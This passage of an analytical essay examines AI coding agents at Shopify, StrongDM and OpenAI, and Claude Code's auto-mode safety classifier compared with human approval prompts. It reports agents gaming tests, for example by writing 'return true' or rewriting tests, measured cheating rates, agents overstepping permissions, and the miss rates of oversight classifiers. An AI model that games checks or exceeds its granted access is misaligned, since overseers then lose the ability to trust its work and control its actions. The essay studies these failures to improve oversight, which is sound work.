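| Early May 2026 (Lütke) | 5,938 employees in 4,450 channels over 30 days | 1,870 pull requests opened in one week; about one in eight of those merged that week was River's |
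| 28 May 2026 (Shopify) | 59,918 sessions in 5,170 channels over 30 days, involving more than 7,000 people | 3,536 pull requests merged in the same period; one in eight of all those merged |
| September 2026 (Farnam Street) | No new count | "Probably up to about 50%" of pull requests now come out of conversations in company chat |

Shopify had about 7,600 employees at the end of 2025, so by late May River was reaching nearly all of them. About one session in 17 led to a merged pull request. Many of the rest were presumably questions or investigations that didn't need one. The September figure suggests rapid growth, but it is a spoken estimate of pull requests created, whereas the May figures count those merged. Moustache Republic's *Shopify Dot Dev 2026* (2026), an outside developer's account of a July session led by Moreno, repeats the May figures.

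The May figures are hard to reconcile. At 1,870 a week, River would open about 8,000 pull requests in 30 days, and at the 77% merge rate Lütke gives, about 6,200 would be merged. Shopify reported 3,536. That week may have been unusually busy, or the 30 days may have included earlier weeks with less use. The figures in the two posts may also measure different things. Lütke writes that River "authored" its share of the code, while Moreno and Libbey write "coauthored". Port's *Inside Shopify's software factory*, a profile by a company that sells tools to software teams, notes that Shopify never defines "coauthored", so a change that an engineer largely rewrote might count the same as one that River wrote alone.

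### What the merge rate measures

According to Lütke, River's merge rate rose from 36% to 77% in two months, without retraining or a change of model. He credits the people who watched River work, noticed where it got stuck and wrote down what was missing. Whatever the cause, reviewers went from looking at almost three pull requests for each one they merged to looking at about 1.3.

Written instructions probably explain some of the rise, since a model will keep breaking a company's conventions if it has no information about them. But employees were also learning what to ask for. Suppose reviewers merge 90% of River's easy changes and 30% of its hard ones. If easy changes grow from 10% of all changes to 78%, the merge rate rises from 36% to 77% without River getting better at either kind. A shift that large in two months seems unlikely, but a smaller one could explain part of the rise. Reviewers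 may also have become more trusting, or more rushed.

Shopify had no comparison group, so the figures can't separate these effects or show what the public channels contributed. To measure that contribution, Shopify would have to give some teams the same agent and skill files but let them work in private.

A change that a reviewer accepted and merged may still be faulty, so a better measure is how often engineers later reverse merged changes. Port cites Farhan Thawar, Shopify's head of engineering, as saying that engineers who use AI ship more pull requests and that the share reversed has stayed roughly the same. This is somewhat reassuring, although the same share of a larger number means more reversals in total. Thawar's statement also dates from early April, when River was only weeks old, and includes no baseline or measurement period.

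People still reviewed River's code, so the merge rate depends on both the agent and its reviewers. Reviewers' time is now scarce. In an April interview with the newsletter Latent Space, Shopify's chief technology officer, Mikhail Parakhin, discussed how the bottleneck in AI coding had moved from writing code to stages such as review. By September Lütke was complaining about "slop grenades", his term for AI-written emails and code that employees pass to colleagues without examining them. In *Shopify CEO says employees' 'slop grenades' are making more work for everyone*, Osmonbekov (2026) also cites a survey of 962 American desk workers. About 38% had received such material, and they estimated that fixing it took 3.4 hours a month. Lütke wasn't talking about River in particular, and a public thread may discourage people from passing on unchecked work because everyone can see who failed to check.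 But the merge rate goes up if reviewers approve such code without checking it properly.

Thawar also worries about "comprehension debt", in which engineers rely on AI so much that they stop understanding their own systems. Lütke responds to a similar worry about junior developers by saying that they learn from watching experts work with River. They can learn to frame a request this way, but it is less clear whether they learn to debug, since the operators Bainbridge described lost their skill while watching a system do the work.

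### Bernstein's curtain

Watching people can also change how they work. Bernstein (2012), in *The Transparency Paradox*, studied a 14,000-worker mobile-phone plant in southern China, where managers could see across production floors the length of several football fields. Three students took jobs on the lines without revealing that they were researchers. Their co-workers taught them faster ways to do the job, and to stop using them whenever a manager came near. One shortcut for attaching barcode labels was at least four times as fast as the official method. Workers hid such shortcuts because explaining them took effort and might get the workers into trouble.

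Bernstein returned planning to test greater visibility. But when engineers hung a curtain between two lines, a worker remarked that the line would be much more productive if curtains closed it off completely, and Bernstein decided to test that instead. He picked two lines at random, each with a day and a night shift, enclosed them for five months, and compared them with the other 28 line-shifts.

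Output on the enclosed lines rose from 216 to 240 defect-free units an hour, while the other lines stayed between 218 and 219. Bernstein puts the gain at as much as 10–15%, but his models that allow for lasting differences between lines give a smaller figure, around 7 or 8%. The night shift believed the curtain was there for the day shift and still improved, so the workers weren't simply responding to being studied. However, the result comes from two lines in one factory, and Bernstein never got to take the curtains down and see whether output fell.

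The workers attributed the gain about equally to fixing small problems on the spot, trying out ideas before having to defend them, and being interrupted less. On one enclosed line, workers who couldn't read the English error messages copied them down. Their line supporter, a junior supervisor, had an engineering manager translate the messages, then posted the translations beside the machines. This is very similar to writing a skill file for River, except that the workers did it behind a curtain rather than in public.

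The curtain hid the workers' actions, but managers could still follow output and quality through the computer system. After about a month, analysts noticed the improvement and people came to see what had changed. Bernstein's experiment is therefore evidence against watching every step, but not against measuring results.

### Watching the agent and the person who asks

A River thread shows both the employee's request and the agent's actions. The factory workers hid their methods so they wouldn't have to explain them or be reprimanded. An AI agent has no career to protect, so publishing its tool calls probably has little downside. Publishing the request is more sensitive because it can reveal what an employee doesn't know. Lütke concedes that asking for help feels different when the whole company can see the question.

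In the closest experiment on this, *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), Almog hired 450 American freelancers to categorise images with AI recommendations. The best performers could win a second job at double the pay. For some workers, the evaluator saw only their accuracy, and for others also how often they had changed an answer to match the AI. Workers in the second group switched to the AI's answer 26.2% of the time, compared with 30.5% in the first, and their accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 79.1%. They followed the AI less even though Almog had told them that evaluators were to judge only how accurate they would be in another round. They were also no better at choosing when to follow it.

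The workers feared that relying on AI would suggest they lacked confidence in their own judgement, and their fear had some basis. When Almog rehired some of them as evaluators, they penalised three extra uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer. In his companion experiment, *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), people used AI less when observed, even though the observers' opinion of them could not affect their pay. This lowered their chances of earning a bonus for accuracy.

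Shopify employees may instead feel pressure to use AI. Lütke told staff in 2025 that using it was "a baseline expectation", and Port reports that it counts in performance reviews. An employee might ask River for help in public partly to be seen doing so, which would raise the number of sessions without improving the work.

Shopify's staff can also work without an audience. Lütke says that people often use three different AI tools, some running dozens of agents at once, so an engineer can try an idea in private and bring it to River later. This probably reduces the harm that Bernstein found, but River's transcripts then lack some of the early attempts and basic questions that a newcomer would learn most from.

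The effect of being watched also depends on who is watching. Bernstein cites a study of supermarket checkouts in which cashiers worked faster when more productive colleagues could see them, and the factory workers he studied were open with one another once the curtain hid them from managers. River's audience is mostly colleagues, but managers can search the same threads. Shopify could approximate the curtain with channels that only one team can read, while keeping test results, merges and reversals visible to everyone. These channels would carry much the same legal exposure as public ones, but would let people ask a naive question in front of eight colleagues instead of 7,000. Shopify could try this with half its teams for a few months, then compare how many changes engineers later reversed in each half.

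## StrongDM and OpenAI teams that ship code without human review

Shopify's employees still review River's code before they merge it. Two small teams dropped that step, one at OpenAI and one at StrongDM, which sells software that controls access to a company's servers and databases. On both teams, agents write all the code, and other software, much of it AI models, decides whether it is good enough. Hu recommends this approach to founders.

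### How agents beat the tests at StrongDM

Justin McCarthy, StrongDM's co-founder and then its chief technology officer, started a three-person AI team in July 2025. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) calls what they built a "software factory". Its rules are that people must neither write nor review code. McCarthy had noticed in late 2024 that agents left to work for a long time had stopped accumulating errors and begun to improve their programs.

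At first the team made little progress without tests, which are small programs that run a piece of code and check its answer. With tests, the agent could find out whether its work passed, but it soon began to take shortcuts. Suppose a function has to decide whether an employee may open a database, and the only test uses an engineer who should get in. The agent can pass by writing the lookup of roles and permissions, or by writing `return true`, which lets everybody in. A second test with someone who should be refused would catch `return true`, but the agent could then write a special case for those two people.

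More thorough tests didn't solve the problem, because the tests were in the same codebase as the program. An agent could rewrite a test to match faulty code, or rewrite the code to pass the test trivially.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini measured this behaviour in *ImpossibleBench* (2025). They altered tests to contradict the written instructions, so an agent could pass only by cheating. On one set of realistic programming tasks, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero. Newer models may behave differently, but the result supports what StrongDM did next.

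The team began to write "scenarios", each describing from start to finish something a user wants to do. It often kept them outside the codebase, much as researchers hold back some data when training a model so they can test it on examples it hasn't seen. The programmer Simon Willison visited the team in October 2025. In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (2026), he compares the hidden scenarios to an outside testing department that tries hard to break a product, which is effective but expensive when people do it.

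### Scoring satisfaction

A scenario such as "a new employee needs access to the finance folder" can go well or badly in many ways, and much of StrongDM's software contains AI agents that may act differently each time. A single pass or fail therefore says little. The team runs the scenarios many times, and an AI model judges whether each run would probably have satisfied the user. The score is

satisfaction = runs judged satisfactory / all runs.

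Suppose the judging model looks at 1,000 runs and passes 970, for a satisfaction score of 97%. It is tempting to conclude that 30 runs failed. But suppose the judge passes every good run and also passes half of the bad ones. Its miss rate, the share of errors that a check lets through, is then 50%. The 30 rejected runs are only half of the failures, so there were 60, and the true figure is 94%. In general,

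failures = rejected runs / (1 − miss rate).

With a miss rate of 90%, the same 30 rejections would mean 300 failures. The score alone can't distinguish these cases. Running more scenarios doesn't help, because it reduces the random error in the 97% but not the judge's error rate.

The factory also acts on the score. If the agents repair whatever caused the 30 rejections, satisfaction rises to 100%, but the 30 failures that the judge missed remain. To find these, someone has to check runs the judge has passed. Since 30 of those 970 runs are bad, a person who read 100 at random would expect to find about three, with about a 4% chance of finding none. The team would learn more about the judge from an hour or two of such reading than from another 100,000 runs.

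An average is also a poor measure for security software. If 10 of the 1,000 runs test whether a dismissed employee loses access, all 10 could fail and satisfaction could still reach 99%, even though an attacker would look for those failures. Satisfaction may also miss cases where a user receives too much access, since that user may have no complaint.

### Simulated copies of Okta and Slack

StrongDM's product had to work with other companies' services. Testing against the real services is slow because they limit how many requests a customer can send, and a burst of strange activity can look like an attack. So the team had agents build copies of Okta, which manages employees' logins, and of Slack, Jira, Google Docs, Google Drive and Google Sheets. McCarthy calls these copies the "Digital Twin Universe". The copies let the team run thousands of scenarios an hour without paying usage fees.

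The copies also let the team cause failures on purpose. For example, it could close 500 employees' accounts in the copy of Okta and make the copy of Slack stop responding halfway through, to see whether the software tries again or leaves 250 former employees with access. Trying this on a live service would be reckless. The team can also replay the same failure after each fix.

Willison reports that the agents worked from each service's public documentation. Taylor, who created the copies, added that he aimed for full compatibility with the most popular software libraries for connecting to the real services. The team then compared each copy with the original "until we stop finding behavioral differences", according to StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe*.

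This comparison gives the factory a standard that its own models didn't write. But it only covers the behaviour somebody thinks to compare, and Okta can change its service afterwards. The team's software would then still get excellent scores for working with the old version of Okta, even if it failed with the current one.

McCarthy suggests that a factory spending less than $1,000 per engineer per day on tokens has room for improvement. Willison puts that at $20,000 a month for each engineer, or $60,000 for a team of three, and doubts that many businesses could justify it. He thinks the methods are worth borrowing at a lower cost.

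### OpenAI's million lines

OpenAI's team started from an empty code repository in late August 2025. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) reports that five months later the repository held about a million lines of code, all written by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Three engineers had directed the agent through roughly 1,500 merged pull requests. The "harness" is the tools, instructions, tests and checks around the model. The product was an internal trial version with hundreds of users at OpenAI and some outside testers. Lopopolo estimates that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand.

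In the Latent Space interview *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, Lopopolo said that for the first month and a half he was ten times slower than if he had written the code himself. When Codex couldn't do something, the engineers built it a tool or split the task into smaller pieces.

Reading the code soon became impractical. At 400 lines an hour, reading a million lines once would take 2,500 hours, about the total working time of three engineers over five months. According to Tessl's *OpenAI's Framework for Shipping Code at 70 PRs/Week* (2026), the problem began when the third engineer joined and pull requests started coming in faster than the team could review them.

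A typical change now goes through these steps:

1. An engineer describes a task, and Codex writes the code and checks its own work.
2. Other agents review the change, and Codex answers their comments.
3. They repeat this until the agent reviewers are satisfied. A person may review the pull request too, but doesn't have to.
4. Codex often merges the change itself.
5. People look at a sample of the merged code.
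6. Before a release, a person decides which version to ship and approves a smoke test, a quick check that the main functions work.

The team therefore checks code after the fact but approves releases beforehand. Lopopolo also described an exception, a newer system called Symphony, which can bring a finished pull request to a person for a quick yes or no. If the answer is no, Symphony throws the work away and an agent starts again.

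At first Codex accepted every comment from the agent reviewers, and some changes never reached a final version. The team then told the reviewers to lean towards merging and to leave out minor problems, and let Codex postpone or dispute their requests. This got the work moving, but it also means the engineers set the reviewers' miss rate partly for speed.

### Turning a fault into a rule

Lopopolo uses sampling to find out what the agents keep getting wrong, which is what sampling does best. He gave the example of a missing timeout. Without a timeout, a program may hang while it waits for another service to reply. When a missing timeout set off an alert, Lopopolo could ask Codex in Slack to add one and to amend the team's reliability guide to require one for every network call. Coding agents and review agents then both work from the new guide.

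If written guidance isn't enough, the team turns it into a linter, a program that scans code and rejects anything that breaks a rule. The error message includes instructions for the agent on how to fix the problem. Linters also enforce the product's overall structure, such as which parts may depend on which others. A linter for timeouts applies the same rule equally strictly to every network call, whatever the code is for.

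The interviewer pointed out that an engineer may turn one incident into a permanent rule without thinking of the exceptions. Lopopolo replied that the agents can push back. That works for written advice, but a linter applies its rules regardless of objections, so the team has to notice and remove a bad rule.

Codex also copies patterns in the repository, including poor ones. The engineers used to spend every Friday clearing up "AI slop". They then wrote down their principles and scheduled agents to search regularly for violations and propose repairs. People can review most of these repairs in under a minute. The team also collects everyone's Codex session logs and has agents search them daily for ways to improve, much as Shopify does with River's transcripts.

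### Why waiting seemed costlier than correcting

The team lets few checks block a merge. When a test fails intermittently, the team often reruns it later. Lopopolo explains that when agents produce far more than people can attend to, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". He says the same policy would be irresponsible for a team with low output.

Suppose one change in 20 contains a fault, and a human reviewer spends 30 minutes on each change and catches four faults in five. Reviewing 100 changes takes 50 hours and stops four faults. Review saves the engineers time only if each of those faults would otherwise take them more than 12.5 hours to deal with. If an agent can usually repair a fault in an afternoon with a few minutes of human help, the engineers save time by merging first and repairing faults afterwards.

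The calculation doesn't hold for faults that nobody can undo, such as a bug that publishes customers' files. Lopopolo's product suited his policy because it was a desktop app, with a person between the merge and the release. He confirmed to Latent Space that his team wasn't building infrastructure that has to run almost without interruption, and he warned against assuming the approach works everywhere.

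Corrections also take more work the longer they are delayed, because other agents copy a bad pattern once it is in the codebase. One careless function could become 50 if it goes undetected for a week. Merging first therefore depends on the regular clean-ups, which Lopopolo says now catch bad patterns daily.

Tessl reports that output has since reached 70 pull requests per engineer per week with GPT-5.5. At 30 minutes each, reviewing them would take 35 hours a week. Tessl gives the starting figure as 3.5 a week, but Lopopolo's own article gives it as 3.5 a day, so output probably grew about fourfold rather than twentyfold.

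### Two loops with a model as the thermometer

Both teams run closed loops in which the instrument that takes the main reading is an AI model.

| | StrongDM | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Scenarios describing what users need | Tasks, acceptance criteria and design rules |
| Main measurement | A model judges simulated runs | Models review the code and try out the app |
| Other measurements | Comparison of the copies with the real services | Linters, speed measurements, users' bug reports |
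| Correction | Agents revise the code until scores are good enough | Agents revise the code, and the team adds rules |
| What people check | Scenarios and scores | Some merged code, and every release |

Some of OpenAI's measurements are as reliable as a thermometer's. Codex can start a separate copy of the app for each change and read its logs, so an engineer can ask it to make the app start in under 800 milliseconds. Timing the startup shows whether Codex has succeeded.

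It is harder to measure whether the app does the right thing. Soon after Lopopolo's article appeared, Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, wrote in *Harness Engineering* (2026) that his measures concentrate on keeping the code maintainable, and that she found no verification of what the software does. She also points out that OpenAI has an interest in people believing that AI can maintain code.

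Her criticism is a little too strong. Codex can reproduce a reported bug by operating the app, fix it, and record videos of the app before and after the fix. But someone has to report the bug first, or state what the app should do. StrongDM's hidden scenarios are a better answer to that problem. McCarthy says little about whether the code will still be easy to change in three years, while OpenAI's team put most of its effort into that, so each team could borrow from the other.

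Taste is even harder to measure. Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026) describes work on getting Claude to build whole applications without human intervention. Part of that work was turning subjective judgements about visual design into something a grader could score.

### Builder and inspector with the same blind spots

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* criticizes StrongDM's factory on two grounds. The first is that the same kind of system builds and inspects the code. Human testers are useful because their assumptions and mistakes differ from the programmer's. When one model writes the code and a similar model judges it, both may overlook the same fault. The agents also aim to score well, which isn't the same as serving users, and the essay warns that subtler versions of `return true` will be harder to catch.

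As with human reviewers, repetition helps only if the misses are random. If the judge misses each of the 60 failures at random half the time, judging every run five times leaves about two undetected (60 / 2⁵). But if it always misses 30 of them because it makes the same mistake as the builder about how access should work, all 30 will still be undetected after the fifth round.

StrongDM's reply, in effect, is that people define what the software should do and hidden scenarios replace code review. Hiding the scenarios deals with an agent that games tests it can see, but does less about a misunderstanding shared by the agent that writes the code and the model that judges it. A judge from another AI developer might help, although models trained on much of the same public code may still make some of the same mistakes. Tests that don't use a model might also help.

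In September 2026 Tibo Sottiaux, who heads Codex at OpenAI, said that the company's review models now outperform people at checking both correctness and security, according to 龙's *Codex主管Tibo*. The models can follow chains of dependencies to errors that a person would need hours to find. Sottiaux thinks people should spend their time discussing what to build and whether it is worth building. Even so, a human reviewer who is weaker than the model can still be useful if they catch faults it misses. If a model misses 10% of faults and a person would catch half of those, using both reduces the miss rate to 5%. That gain has to justify the person's time, and for a login system it may well do so.

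The essay's second objection is about responsibility. The law generally assumes that somebody looked at the work, and here nobody did. If an access system fails because of an error nobody saw, the blame could fall on the engineers who designed the factory, the company that sold the product or the developer of the model. A customer who asks how StrongDM built the software would learn that agents wrote it, other agents tested it and the scores were high enough, but would have no standard for judging whether that is acceptable. The contract would probably still contain the "as is" disclaimer that software companies used when people wrote every line.

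"Nobody looked" is true of the code but an exaggeration for the whole process, since the essay says that StrongDM's engineers design the specifications and curate the scenarios. The engineers could be held accountable for both, and a customer could ask to see them. The essay also suggests that a confident vendor might offer a warranty tied to satisfaction scores, though no one has yet. The buyer would also want to know the judge's miss rate, since a score of 97% could mean 60 failures or 300.

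Lopopolo compares his position to leading an organisation of 500 people, where it would be wrong for him to examine every pull request. The comparison fits his workload, but in a human organisation of that size somebody else has usually read each change, and in his team perhaps no one has. A colleague once replaced the connection that let Codex control the app, and Lopopolo didn't find out until later. The team meets for 45 minutes every day to keep up with its own product. For seven engineers that comes to about 26 hours a week, and any comparison with code review should include that time.

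The most serious risk the essay raises is that after some years without reading code, nobody will be able to work out why a system failed. Bainbridge made the same argument about plant operators. Agents can now do much of the diagnosis, so the danger is greatest when they can't recognise the fault either.

### Studies of agent-written code

Several studies suggest what a human reviewer might catch. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI models, asked maintainers of open-source projects to review agents' solutions to a standard set of programming problems. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the automated tests. Some of the rejected solutions had poor style, which matters less if only agents will read the code, but others broke other code or didn't solve the problem. The agents dated from mid-2024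 to late 2025.

Security looked worse. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) tested agents on 200 features from real projects where human programmers had once introduced a security flaw. With Claude 4 Sonnet, one agent produced working code for 61% of the features, but code that was both working and secure for only 10.5%, so about five in six of its working solutions were insecure. The rate would be lower for ordinary work, because the researchers chose only features where people had already made security mistakes. But an access-control product contains many such features, and ordinary functional tests would have passed all the insecure solutions.

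Human review also has limits. Faros AI, which sells tools for tracking engineering work, analysed data from more than 10,000 developers for *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025). Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, and their review times were 91% longer. The study can't show that AI caused the whole difference, but the result fits Lopopolo's experience. A company that doubles its output and keeps human review has to add reviewers, accept longer queues or spend less time reviewing each change.

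All three studies mostly concern models that are at least a year old, and today's agents are much more capable. Settling the matter for these two teams would require comparing the number of faults that reached their users with the number for a similar team with human reviewers. McCarthy and Lopopolo give neither figure.

### What became of the two projects

Ordman (2026) reports in *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization* that the security company Delinea completed its purchase of StrongDM on 5 March 2026, a month after McCarthy published his rules. Two weeks later, Delinea and Yubico (2026), which makes physical security keys, announced a product for companies with their own software factories. With the product, a person has to use a key to approve any serious step, such as releasing code to customers, before an agent can take it.

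This restores the requirement for approval before release, which OpenAI's team had kept. It also answers part of the Stanford essay, because the company can prove who approved what, but the signature doesn't show that the person read or understood the code. McCarthy has since founded Diffusion, which a conference listing on Sched describes as building software factories for "high-consequence settings".

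Other companies have taken up parts of the method. *Trying the Software factory pattern* (Larson, 2026) describes an experiment at the financial company Imprint. Larson's agent first checks that a project has a written goal and a dashboard or database query that measures progress towards it. If either is missing, the agent works with him to create it. It then picks tasks, writes pull requests and asks for review. Larson found that he had been keeping part of each project's goal in his head, so his earlier agents could work on a project but couldn't check whether their work was moving it towards that goal.

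OpenAI has since used the approach in a product for the public. Brian Yang told a conference in November 2026 that his team had built ChatGPT's advertising product with Codex and no human-written code, as InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026) reports. The team used several layers of tests, isolated environments and reviews of pull requests in batches. Yang listed slop and unsafe actions by agents among the problems, and advised other companies to adopt the method gradually. Across OpenAI, every pull request now also goes through an automatic security scan. Sottiaux says that a flagged change can't be merged, so the company accepts a delay rather than fixing security faults afterward.

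## Human approval against an automated check in Claude Code

Reviewing finished code doesn't cover everything a coding agent does, because the agent also runs commands while it works. A command can delete a database or send a password to the wrong server without changing the code. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally showed the user what it was about to do and waited for approval before running a command or changing a file. Since August 2026, an automated check has made most of these decisions by default.

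### From prompts to auto mode

Prior approval often interrupts people. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) quotes a developer who complained that having to click something every 10 seconds defeated the point of working faster. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of the prompts and over time stopped paying close attention to them, a problem the company calls approval fatigue.

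Users could avoid the prompts by running Claude Code in a sandbox, but a sandbox takes effort to set up and interferes with tasks that need the network. They could also switch the checks off, and by mid-2026 a quarter of interactive sessions started that way, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). For many users, then, the alternative to an automated check was no check rather than human approval.

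Auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, still checks actions before they run but gives the job to a classifier. It works like this:

1. Claude chooses an action. If the action can't change anything, such as searching a file, it goes ahead at once.
2. For riskier actions, the classifier compares the action with what the user asked for and with more than twenty rules. These cover such things as irreversible deletion, sending data outside the company and weakening security.
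3. A fast filter gives a yes or no. If the filter objects, the classifier reasons through the case before deciding.
4. An allowed action runs without a prompt. If the classifier blocks the action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task.
5. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person.

Someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account. The classifier blocked this because the role went far beyond the request. This is a closed loop that works on proposed actions. It corrects the errors it catches before the action happens, so those errors have no detection delay.

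The second look in step 3 reduces wrongful blocks but makes the classifier miss more cases in which Claude oversteps. On 10,000 actions from Anthropic's own staff, the fast filter alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5%, and the second look cut that to 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped, however, the second look raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. OpenAI's team made a similar tradeoff when it told its review agents to lean towards merging. Anthropic could accept wrongful blocks at this rate because each one usually leads only to a retry. Twenty wrongful blocks would take about 5,000 actions, so a session that reaches that limit much sooner probably involves a real disagreement about what Claude may do.

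Auto mode became the default on Anthropic's individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode on every plan from release 2.1.283. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps.

### One dangerous command in each session

To justify the change, Anthropic compared the classifier with people. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in a test environment. The testers knew they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it was harmless because only the text had changed.

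The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, while the classifier blocked 937. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and that the testers rejected 6 that the classifier allowed. The testers and the classifier therefore both stopped 137 commands (143 − 6) and both allowed 110 (1,053 − 137 − 800 − 6).

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
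|---|---|---|---|
| Person rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A person alone caught 13.6% of the commands, and the classifier alone caught 89.0%. If either could stop a command, together they would have caught 943, or 89.6%, which is six more than the classifier alone caught in 1,053 sessions. If each session had 30 prompts, people would have answered about 31,600 prompts to catch those six.

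The classifier let through 116 commands that the testers could still have caught. At their overall rate of 13.6%, they would have caught about 16 of these, but they caught only 6, or 5%. The commands that got past the classifier seem to have been harder for people too, so human review added less than its average catch rate suggests. A more attentive reviewer could still make a difference, since catching half of the 116 would raise the combined rate to 94.5%.

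Testers' attention declined during the session. They rejected about 17% of the early dangerous commands but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Some of the decline may reflect which testers got that far, because those who click through prompts without reading them reach the fiftieth sooner. But the fall of more than two-thirds fits what decades of research on attention would predict.

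A detection rate isn't enough for a comparison, since a check that blocked everything would score 100%. Anthropic gives no figure for how many harmless commands the testers rejected or the classifier would have blocked in this experiment. The 0.4% from the earlier test is the best available guide, and it suggests the classifier doesn't get its score by blocking indiscriminately.

### Why people stop looking

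By August, users were approving 97% of prompts. That doesn't prove they were careless, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts if one in 1,000 were dangerous. Responses to the planted commands are much better evidence, because users should have rejected those commands.

Psychologists call the general problem automation complacency, which *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* defines as monitoring an automated system less than one should and missing its failures as a result. Both novices and experts do this, especially when the system is very reliable. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) summarises Parasuraman and Manzey's finding that complacency also resists training and instruction. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites research supporting Bainbridge's point that attention fades with time.

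Rarity itself makes people miss more of what they are looking for. In a laboratory search task described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Radiologists show the same effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening over nine months. Six radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a session where half of the cases were positive. Radiologists missed a much larger share of the cancers during normal screening than in that session.

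An experiment by Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, reported in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), fits this pattern. They asked volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. With an ordinary prompt, the volunteers rejected 45% of the unsafe requests, more than three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. The people and tasks were different, so rarity can't explain the whole gap. But in everyday work, far fewer than half of an agent's actions are dangerous, and dangerous actions probably occur less than once per session.

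Doctors have long had a similar problem with prescribing software that warns them about possible drug interactions. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites a study in which doctors overrode a median of 87% of these warnings. At one hospital, staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission, of which 92% were clinically insignificant and only about four mattered. The hospital redesigned the system to produce 75% fewer alerts, and acceptance improved. If the remaining 12 alerts included all four that mattered, the share worth reading rose from one in 12 to one in three.

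Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) distinguish two possible causes of alert fatigue in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. People may have too much to process, or repeated exposure to the same alert may dull their response. Cutting the number of prompts should help with both, but it helps most if the remaining prompts are more likely to matter.

Telling developers to be more careful probably won't be enough. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Of the people who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% did this, compared with 43% of those who didn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how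 often and how long people had used agents.

### Better prompts

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 cases, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files, so even a careful reader could have approved it.

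Hossain and colleagues tested prompts that give the reviewer more context. Suppose a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent later asks to send the auditor `report.csv`, a file it built from the raw invoices. An ordinary prompt shows the correct recipient and an ordinary file name, but not the user's restriction or the file's source. Reviewers approved 55% of the unsafe requests with ordinary prompts, and 24% with a prompt that repeated the user's restriction and showed where the file had come from.

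The fuller prompt also raised the median decision time from 16 to 33 seconds, or from about 14 minutes to 28 for 50 prompts. The reviewers found it more tiring and rejected slightly more of the legitimate requests. Fuller prompts are a good idea for the few decisions that need a person, but adding 14 minutes of reading to each session would give people another reason to switch the prompts off.

### Plans and interruptions

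In Claude Code's Plan Mode, Claude sets out what it intends to do, and the user can edit, approve or reject the whole plan before work begins. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single prompts. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) says that users tend to most want to exercise judgement over the overall strategy.

This is good evidence that users read plans, but it doesn't show that they are 13 times as good at catching dangers in them. A developer may reject a plan because it uses the wrong library or misses a requirement, but a prompt to list some files offers no comparable reason to object. Users also approve plans before the agent has discovered most of the problems it will have to deal with. Two hours into an approved plan, an agent may delete a colleague's files because the disk is full, even though the plan didn't include deleting them. Reviewing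 plans and checking individual actions therefore catch different kinds of error, and people seem much better suited to reviewing plans.

As users gain experience, they choose to approve fewer actions individually. Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy analysed millions of interactions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Over the same range, interruptions rise from about 5% to 9% of turns, where a turn is one stretch of work by Claude. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every step, which leaves little need to interrupt, to letting Claude work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

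The change may have other explanations. People who reach 750 sessions may have trusted agents more from the start, and more cautious users may have given up earlier. Anthropic's text, reprinted as The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), notes that approving each action was the default at the time, so some of the change may just be people adjusting the settings to their liking. Even experienced users interrupt fewer than 10% of turns.

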